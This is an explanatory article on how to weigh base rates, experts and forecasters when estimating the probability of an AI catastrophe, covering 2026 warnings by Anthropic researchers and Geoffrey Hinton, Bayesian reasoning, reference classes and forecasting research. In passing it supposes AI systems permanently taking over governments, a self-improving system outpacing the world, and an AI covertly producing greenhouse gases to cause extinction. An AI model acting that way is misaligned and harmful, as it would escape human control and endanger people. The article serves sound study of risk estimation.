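# How much weight to give base rates, experts and newcomers when estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe

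## What is being estimated, and who is offering estimates

The risk of an AI catastrophe is the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill much or all of humanity. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and philosophers have estimated this probability, often called "p(doom)", at anywhere from well under 1% to near-certainty. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so there are no past cases to check these estimates against. Legislators and investors who have to act on the question must decide whose judgement to trust, and how far.

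These estimates became widely known in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems keep to human intentions) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This was his personal view, not an Anthropic estimate, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out.

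On 9 September the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about the claim. He answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that 1% would be "very foolish", but that nobody really knows how to arrive at a sensible figure, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the warning. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's number has no basis in science or research, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article on their dispute.

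### The date

Some news outlets soon merged the two Anthropic statements, although Coxon, the whistleblower, had given a date without a probability, and Hubinger had given the probability with a later date. The Irish Times reported a "more than 10 per cent chance" that all humans would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030, and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in its body. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) kept the ten years but attributed the 10% to Coxon. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* fairly reported Coxon's warning on its own, with the year 2030 and no probability.

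If the danger is equal in every year, the slip more than doubles the risk that Hubinger stated. A decade counted from September 2026 ends in September 2036, and 10% over those ten years is about 1.05% a year, or about 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over the full decade.

Even that conversion is only a guide, because Hubinger does not think the danger is equal every year. In a follow-up post quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he judged the risk from present models to be low. He worries about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arising once AI systems improve their own successors. His figure for 2030 could be close to zero or close to the whole 10%, depending on when he expects that to happen.

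Hinton's figures show how loosely people attach dates to their estimates. In September he accepted 10% for one decade. In October he told the Guardian that the chance of extinction was 10–20% over the coming decades, as 凤凰网 reported. Three decades at 10% each would give 27%, so the October range fits the September figure only if most of the danger comes early. That is possible, since Hinton also said in September that the window in which he expects a disaster had shrunk from 30–50 years to ten years or less. More likely, he was not calculating so precisely. He told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something very serious could happen, and he compared the situation to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. His numbers are good evidence that he considers the risk far from negligible, but poor evidence for choosing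 10% over 20%.

### The event

Numbers also change their meaning with the event, and people often confuse three events.

- An **AI-caused catastrophe** is an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population, at present over 800 million people. Example: terrorists use AI to design a virus, a billion people die, and the survivors rebuild.
- **Extinction** is the death of every human. Example: the same virus leaves no survivors.
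- An **existential catastrophe** is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Example: AI systems take over governments and industry for good, and people live on with no say in their future.

Extinction caused by AI counts as all three events, so nobody can consistently think it more likely than either of the other two. Either of those two could be more likely than the other, because each can happen alone. The billion deaths in the first example are a catastrophe but not an existential one, while the bloodless takeover in the third is an existential catastrophe that doesn't meet the 10% threshold.

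September's coverage often blurred these distinctions. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, as writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, ended the quotation at "extinction", which narrowed a claim about something like existential catastrophe to one about extinction alone. The word "doom" also blurs the distinctions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described it as a catch-all, and listed Hinton's range for extinction alongside an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of the chance that things go "really, really badly".

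Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes losing control of AI from the mass death that might follow. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano warned that month of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control. Christiano then wrote that if humans lose control, "most people could die". Longterm Wiki summarises an older estimate of his, which was also for AI takeover rather than extinction.

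| Who | Event | Period | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | next decade | over 10% | CBS News |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" | NDTV |
| Hinton, October 2026 | extinction caused by AI | coming decades | 10–20% | 凤凰网 |
| Amodei, 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | 25% | Axios |
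| Christiano, older estimate | AI takeover | none stated | 22% | Longterm Wiki |
| Nine "expert forecasters", 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | by 2200 | 30.5% | The Irish Times |
| Superforecasters and others, 2023 | AI kills at least 10% of people | by 2100 | 2.1% | The Irish Times |
| Superforecasters and others, 2023 | extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | 0.38% | The Irish Times |

The 2023 rows are out of date, as the Forecasting Research Institute, which organises forecasting panels, has newer figures from 2026. But they still show why the event and date behind each estimate matter. A reader who looked only at the last column would think that nine experts and a panel of forecasters differed eightyfold (30.5% against 0.38%), but the two groups were asked about different events and about dates a century apart.

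Some estimates are also conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is nearly certain that everyone will die *if* somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. A person could agree with him completely, think there is a one in ten chance that anybody builds such a system within the decade, and so put the risk for the decade at about 10%. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) wrongly treated his near-certainty and the figures from Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei as "different numbers on the same claim".

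### What a probability of a single event means

"The chance that AI kills everyone by 2036" is a **degree of belief**, a measure of how strongly a person expects something. It cannot be a frequency, like the share of a factory's lamps that fail, because there is only one 2036. Someone whose degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 10% would have no preference between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if they draw a black ball at random from an urn with 10 black balls and 90 white ones.

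**Odds** express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 1% is 1 to 99, and 50% is 1 to 1. Odds are handy because they make it easy to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The rule for this is **Bayes' rule**, which in odds form reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

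The **likelihood ratio** is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, before a smoke alarm sounds, a householder puts the chance of a fire at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The alarm goes off in 90% of fires, and toast sets it off 9% of the time when there is no fire, so the likelihood ratio is 90/9, or 10. Multiplying the householder's odds by 10 gives 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A neighbour who had already seen smoke and started at 1 to 1 would go to 10 to 1, or about 91%. The two agree on the likelihood ratio but reach very different probabilities because their starting odds were so different.

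Agreement between experts is weaker evidence when one is responding to the other's number. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), the BBC's presenter asked Hinton whether he believed there was a "greater than 10% chance" of AI killing all humans within a decade. Hinton had Hubinger's number in front of him when he called 10% not unreasonable, and he might have said the same of 5% or 20%. His answer is some evidence that the risk is serious, but a reader should not count it as a separate estimate of 10%.

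**Calibration**, one measure of how good a forecaster is, is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of fifty events and about five of them occur, she is well calibrated at 10%. Calibration alone is a weak test, though. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

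The **Brier score** also rewards a forecaster for distinguishing days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. She is just as well calibrated, but she scores 0.09.

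### Two meanings of "outside view"

In forecasting, an **outside view** is an estimate based on how often similar cases turned out a certain way. The set of similar cases is the **reference class**. In ordinary speech, "outside view" can instead mean the opinion of somebody outside the field.

Suppose a family is planning a new kitchen, and their builder finished fourteen of her last twenty kitchens late. The outside view then gives a 70% chance of delay. A cousin, who is a dentist, looks over the plans and says three weeks should be enough. He is an outsider, but his estimate is an **inside view** because he built it from the causes and details of the case itself. The builder is the expert, and she could take the outside view by consulting her own records.

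The same holds for AI. An estimate such as Hubinger's looks like an inside view because his stated reasons are about mechanism. He says that superintelligence may arise through self-improvement and that nobody yet has a plan for aligning it. One could arrive at his figure by assuming, for illustration, a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives. An outsider who thinks the figure absurd may also be reasoning about mechanism, but with less knowledge of it.

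### Whose judgement there is to weigh

An outside view supplies **base rates**, which are how often something has happened in similar past cases. The optimists described in the Los Angeles Times take roughly this approach. They argue that nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug all inspired predictions of doom, and that most such predictions failed because people fixed the problems as they came up. Hinton would reply to such arguments that humans have never before made anything that may soon be smarter than they are, so the older cases may not be similar enough to count.

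**Domain experts** have professional knowledge of the subject. With AI, that may mean building systems, studying their safety or studying policy, and expertise in one does not necessarily carry over to the others. Huang and Hinton both know a great deal about the technology, but they disagree about whether an estimate of the risk means anything.

**Superforecasters** are generalists whom researchers selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, where most questions resolved within about a year. They usually have no special knowledge of AI.

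**Newcomers** are people who have only recently examined the case for AI catastrophe, even if they are eminent in another field. A great many people became newcomers in September 2026, when Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing on the dangers for his colleagues. Opinion polls can count newcomers without showing whether their reasons are good.

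Nobody in any of these groups has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that forecasts are guesses, and in the book she concludes that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". Yet she also writes there that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the nine experts. That judgement gives the superforecasters' estimates more weight, and it needs some basis other than past success at predicting AI catastrophes.

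We won't get a track record soon by waiting, either. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and the decade passes safely. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, both excellent. By Bayes' rule, the safe decade favours the second person with a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If both repeated their estimates every ten years, it would take 32 safe decades in a row before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1. If extinction did occur, nobody would be left to score the estimates. A useful track record must therefore come from other questions, and someone has to show that skill at those questions carries over to this one.

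## Base rates for an event without precedent

People can use a base rate to estimate a risk without first deciding whose opinion to trust. Base rates work well for building projects, but with AI it is hard to decide which cases are similar.

### Where the outside view works

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo explained the outside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) with a story from Kahneman's career. In the 1970s he was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked the members to write down how long they would need to finish a draft, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly weaker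 than average, and it ended up taking another eight years to finish.

The expert already knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. He had been thinking about this team and its plans, and had not thought to compare the project with similar ones.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called **reference class forecasting**. The planner chooses a set of finished projects, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes an early use of it on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected to pay £320 million, including a reserve for surprises. Using the results of earlier rail projects, consultants calculated that the city should budget £357 million for an even chance of not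 overspending, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

Base rates work for railway budgets because dozens of railways have been finished and anyone can look up what they cost. The causes of overruns also recur, since planners are optimistic, politicians change the route, and diggers hit unmapped pipes. Even a poorly chosen reference class does limited damage. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found average overruns of about 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. A planner who mistakenly used roads to forecast a railway would set the budget about a sixth too low.

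### Four classes for AI

Every case belongs to many classes, and an event can be much more frequent in one class than in another. Philosophers call this the **reference class problem**. People have proposed at least four classes for AI.

| Reference class | What happened | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that some new danger would end civilisation | All have failed so far | Risk close to zero |
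| Powerful new technologies, such as electricity and the internet | Accidents and upheaval, but nothing that killed 10% of humanity | Low risk, and damage that people can repair |
| Species that met a more capable one, namely humans | Most large mammals of the Americas died out after people arrived, and so did every other human species | High risk of extinction |
| Societies that met a much stronger one | The native population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90%, while Japan kept its independence | High risk of catastrophe or lost control, lower risk of extinction |

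The record of failed doom predictions appeals to people who have heard many false alarms. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom and say they have no special knowledge of AI. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. But this record is a flawed guide to extinction, because if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to add it to the list. Every list that anyone can read therefore contains only failures. Disasters with survivors are a fairer test, and at least one, the Black Death, probably killed more than 10% of the people then alive.

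The best-known defence of using new technologies as the reference class is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but they reject treating it like a separate species. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that they infer that AI is continuous with earlier technologies from the claim that its effects will arrive gradually. The objection is fair, because a new predator can take a century to spread across an island and still be unlike anything that lived there before. But the reply would also have to show that AI is similarly unlike earlier technologies.

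Each class also contains smaller classes with different rates. Other human species all disappeared (though scientists dispute how far our ancestors were to blame), but fewer than 2% of mammal species have died out since 1500. So the estimate depends on whether humans facing AI would be more like those other human species or more like mammals in general. Among human societies, most of the deaths in the Americas after Europeans arrived came from diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be with AI.

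### Laplace's rule

An estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe can't usefully start at exactly zero, even though an event that has never happened seems to have a base rate of zero. Under Bayes' rule, odds that start at zero stay at zero whatever the evidence, so a person who started there would still put the risk at zero after watching AI systems seize one country after another. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that any estimate of the existential threat from technology start from zero, which can't be right if taken literally.

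The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this in the eighteenth century. Under his **rule of succession**, if an event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that, before the trials began, every possible frequency between 0 and 1 was equally likely. It gives a probability of 1/2 before any trials and 1/12, or about 8%, after ten trials without the event.

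The risk over a decade is the chance of at least one event in ten yearly trials. After n years without an event, the chance that the next year also passes without one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, the chance for the year after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying ten of these together cancels most of the terms and leaves (n + 1)/(n + 11), so the chance of at least one event is 10/(n + 11).

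Suppose we count the years since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Then n is 70, and the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade is 10/81, or about 12%. Now suppose we count the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, because nothing wiped us out in any of them. Then the chance of extinction in the next decade is 10/300,011, or about 0.003%.

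The first answer is about 3,700 times the second only because of the choice of n, since s is zero in both and nobody disputes the facts. A third person could start counting at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, on the grounds that earlier AI was too weak to be relevant. That would make n equal to 4 and the risk for the decade 67%.

None of these figures is very reliable. The rule treats all trials as alike, but the computers of 1956 could not have killed everybody, and for most of the 300,000 years there were no computers. The 12% is close to the figure Hubinger gave in September, but this is a coincidence and shouldn't make anyone more confident in his estimate.

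Averaging the reference classes doesn't help much either. Someone who gives 90% of the weight to the long history of our species and 10% to the short history of AI arrives at an estimate of about 1.2%. Nearly all of that comes from the short history, and its 10% weight is a guess about how relevant it is.

### One name for several methods

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people were using "outside view" for methods with little in common. The term used to mean reference class forecasting, but people had also begun to use it for extending a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts or to the crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction.

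Kokotajlo objects that people call several different methods the "outside view", so the good reputation of one makes the others seem reliable too. Researchers have evidence from studies of planning and from forecasting tournaments that base rates improve forecasts, but this evidence doesn't support dismissing AI catastrophe because it sounds strange. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that the other methods are worthless, but he recommends that people drop the term and say which method they are using, so that others can ask how well it works.

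His advice clarifies much of the argument about AI. Someone who says that, on the outside view, AI will be like nuclear power, which people learned to manage, has made only one comparison. To get a base rate, they would have to list the other dangerous technologies and count how many of them people learned to manage. Someone who replies that humans drove the mammoths to extinction has also made only one comparison. Both must explain why AI resembles their chosen case in the ways that matter, and that explanation is an inside view.

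### Whether AI belongs in any series

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson placed AI in a series of large increases in the rate of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 280 with farming and 60 with industry. Another jump of that size would give an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Many people and places shared in the earlier growth, although some gained far more than others, and Hanson expected the same again.

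Yudkowsky denied that AI belongs in the same series as farming and industry. Those changed what people did, but the human brain stayed much the same throughout. An AI that could improve its own design would be improving the system that makes the improvements, so each gain could speed up the next. He thought a single system might pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a short time. In his view, the outside view had been shown to work only where new cases have the same causes as the old ones, as with student essays or building projects.

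Hanson answered that a causal story also relies on general ideas, such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement". He thought we should trust such ideas in an unfamiliar case only if they had already worked in many familiar ones, and that Yudkowsky's had not. His objection is reasonable, but his own series contains only two jumps, which is very little to forecast from.

The two men were arguing about how fast AI would grow and how far power would concentrate. Those questions affect the chance that everybody dies, though the men weren't debating that chance itself. People can notice and correct a dangerous system if thousands of firms advance together over several years, but they may not get the chance if one system outgrows all the others within a week.

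### When the argument may be wrong

People can sometimes estimate an unprecedented risk without a reference class if they have a theory they can trust. In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it. The first test, in 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

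But good physicists also make mistakes. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and it released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were interested in claims that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had only a minute chance of destroying the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

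P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed.

Suppose an argument puts the risk of some experiment at one in a million. It has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00010099

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the figure in the argument, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total. It would be far more useful to have other people check the reasoning, because that could lower the chance of a flaw.

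The correction can also lower an estimate. Suppose somebody argues that AI is 95% likely to kill everyone. A listener thinks the argument has a 60% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, she would put the risk at 2%. Her overall estimate is then 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.6, or about 39%.

The formula still leaves us with the problem of base rates, because P(X|not A) is the probability we should give X if the argument fails. In the first example, lowering that probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces the total risk to about two in a million. So the result depends heavily on a number that has to come from a reference class or from intuition.

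### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor think this difficulty rules out using such estimates in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they wrote that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory, or skill at earlier forecasts. They argued that all three fail for AI.

They said the past cases fail because animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They granted that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that even car insurance has no single correct reference class. But choosing a different set of drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, while switching between the two main choices of n above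 changes the estimate by a factor of thousands.

Asteroid risk can be estimated with a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which lets them work out how often large ones should occur, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to ruin world agriculture. No comparable theory covers the behaviour of companies, governments and future AI systems.

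A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND shows the limits of physical reasoning. According to Breakthrough Journal, RAND concluded that AI could not cause extinction through nuclear war, because there are too few usable warheads, but might do so by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The magazine reasonably asked why an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to make those gases could not also build more warheads. RAND could count the existing warheads, but it had to assume what the AI would be able to do. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the study, seems to recognise the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him as calling extinction forecasts "prophecies" that depend on assumptions nobody can test.

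The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's skill. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe her, because predicting elections is so unlike predicting aliens. They added that an ordinary track record cannot reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion questions to tell reliably from their Brier scores who was better.

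The trillion figure depends on that set-up, in which only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. A test of only rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, we could be fairly sure that her estimates were too high, because if they were right, this would happen only about one time in twenty. Telling one in ten thousand from one in a million would take about 30,000 questions, which is still impractical. The election forecaster's problem would also remain, because skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

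Their argument doesn't show that the risk is small. They think there are good reasons to expect exaggerated estimates, and they left aside the reasons to expect underestimates because the people who want to restrict AI are the ones relying on high estimates. In their view, a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject. A person could accept this view of the burden of proof while privately believing that the risk is 10%.

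When p(doom) filled the news in September 2026, they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction arguing that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They do not accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead, and they favour numerical forecasts in general. Narayanan advises a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to collect such forecasts about AI. The introduction adds no new evidence about the risk. They aimed it mainly at policymakers, who may mistake a p(doom) for the output of a tested model.

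### Deciding without an agreed number

Carissa Véliz, the Oxford philosopher who called such forecasts guesses, also thinks they can do harm. She told The Irish Times that people's wishes influence their predictions, and that frightened people may hand power to those who do not deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. She would rather we thought of the future as something that people produce. Her warning about fear would apply even to an accurate forecast.

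The usual reply to all these critics is that decisions imply a probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $80 billion and would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. If a government values each life at $1 million, the loss would be $800 trillion, so the measure is worth buying if the risk is above one in ten thousand. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower, even if no official has estimated it. A reader made a similar point in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they could be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk.

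The reply is correct, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. It identifies the threshold that matters, and the government must still judge whether the risk is above or below it. The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If the measure removed just a tenth of the danger, it would be worth adopting only if the risk were above one in a thousand. Estimates of p(doom) rarely come with a figure for how much a given policy would help. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about forecasts in general in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report on when AI might match humans at most work. They recommend asking how the outlook would change under different policies, and they point out that military planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is.

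Critics also worry that if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny probability of it can justify almost any restriction. Homeland Security News Wire objects that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of how likely it is. That is true, and it is a good reason to distrust a policy justified entirely by a tiny probability that nobody can check.

Some precautions are justified even without an estimate of the risk from AI. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, their follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the recent warnings of extinction sincere but wrong, yet agree that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. According to a 2019 report they cite, a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and preparing would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries, or at most about $16 billion a year worldwide. At $1 million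 per life, 50 million deaths would be a loss of $50 trillion, so preparations that prevented even a tenth of those deaths would pay for themselves if such a pandemic came more than about once in 300 years. The influenza of 1918 killed roughly that many people a century ago. One case in a century is a crude base rate, but it is enough to justify the spending, and the same preparations would help if somebody used AI to design a virus. Halting the development of AI would cost far more, and governments have no comparable base rate for judging whether the risk is high enough to justify it.

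## Whether knowledge of a field improves forecasts

Knowing how something works does not always make a person good at predicting it. This matters to a government without a usable base rate, because it has to rely on somebody's judgement and the obvious people to ask are those who know AI. Psychologists have spent decades studying the difference between understanding and forecasting in other fields, and since 2025 there have been some results for AI.

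### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often professionals' intuitions are wrong. Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions were often right. The two men set out to write about their disagreement and found that they agreed on most of it. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), gave two conditions that must hold before experience makes a person's intuitions reliable:

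- The environment is regular, which means that there are stable links between signs people can observe and what happens afterwards.
- People get enough practice to learn those links, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Some nurses in newborn intensive care can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it. They can do this because sick babies show early signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. People who pick shares by instinct have no such advantage, because if public information showed that a share was going to rise, other traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

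Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions in most of their work, since they make predictions every day and see the results the next. But they are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail, probably because hail is rarer and they get less practice at it. Kahneman and Klein call this **fractionated expertise**, meaning a professional has real skill at some parts of the job and little at others. They think that most professions are like this and that people find it hard to see where their own skill ends. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she is right.

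Political analysts who forecast many years ahead meet neither condition. Wars and revolutions differ from one another, and by the time the outcome is known, the analyst can usually explain away a mistake. Kahneman and Klein illustrate the difficulty by imagining that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls. The twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody can specify.

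AI researchers get feedback on some kinds of forecasts but not others. Someone who trains AI models learns within days or weeks whether a change has worked. Companies publish their new models' scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, several times a year, and those scores have mostly risen. So researchers have a fair chance to become good at predicting next year's scores. But nobody has had any feedback on whether superhuman AI would kill people, so researchers have not had the same chance to become good at forecasting extinction.

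These conditions apply to intuition, but an expert can also reason step by step from a theory. In the 1940s, physicists correctly calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. They had no earlier cases to practice on, but their physics was good enough for the calculation. An AI researcher with an equally good theory of how advanced AI systems behave wouldn't need practice either, but no such theory exists yet.

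### Twenty years of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of expert forecasting as a book, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics in a project that ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins, each question had three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain ground at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10.

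According to the online magazine Cato Unbound's summary of Tetlock's results, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who were comfortable with loose ends, whom Tetlock called foxes, did better than those who wanted definite answers, whom he called hedgehogs.

In Tetlock's study, general knowledge of politics improved forecasts a great deal, and further specialisation added very little. Gavin Leech, a researcher at the consultancy Arb, went back to Tetlock's book and found that its "dilettantes" were mainly people with doctorates who were forecasting outside their own speciality. Undergraduates did far worse than either the dilettantes or the specialists. So a specialist on Russia may forecast Russian politics no better than a specialist on Brazil, but both will easily beat a student. People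 often cite the study as proof that expertise is useless for prediction, but this seems to be a misreading. Kahneman and Klein also seem to have been wrong when they wrote that the experts did no better than "untrained readers of newspapers".

The experts may also have been able to forecast better than they did. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the study had no competition and no public winners. Tetlock had also promised the experts anonymity to get them to take part, so they had little reason to try hard.

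### Forecasting for a score

The next project was a tournament, which gave forecasters a strong reason to try. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran it from 2011 to 2015 between five teams of researchers. Each team recruited its own forecasters and looked for the best way to combine their answers. A typical question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

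The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. In the first two years, its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. It was 60% more accurate than the plain average of a control group and 40% more accurate than the other teams. Tetlock and colleagues credited better recruits, training and teamwork with improvements of roughly 10% each, and a better formula for combining the forecasts with a further 35%.

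Each year the organisers of this project put the top 2% of forecasters, known as superforecasters, in teams together. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if they had merely been lucky. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) examined over 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events, and found that individuals' skill was surprisingly consistent over time. The project's forecasters were also hardly more overconfident than weather forecasters.

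Political forecasting is therefore possible, at least over short periods. Tournaments help because they meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition, a chance to learn from feedback. Every question has a clear answer, and forecasters get a score within months.

Yet these results are less useful for judging estimates of extinction risk than they may appear. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions looked less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Someone who forecasts well in that range may still be unable to tell a 0.4% risk from a 4% risk. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%.

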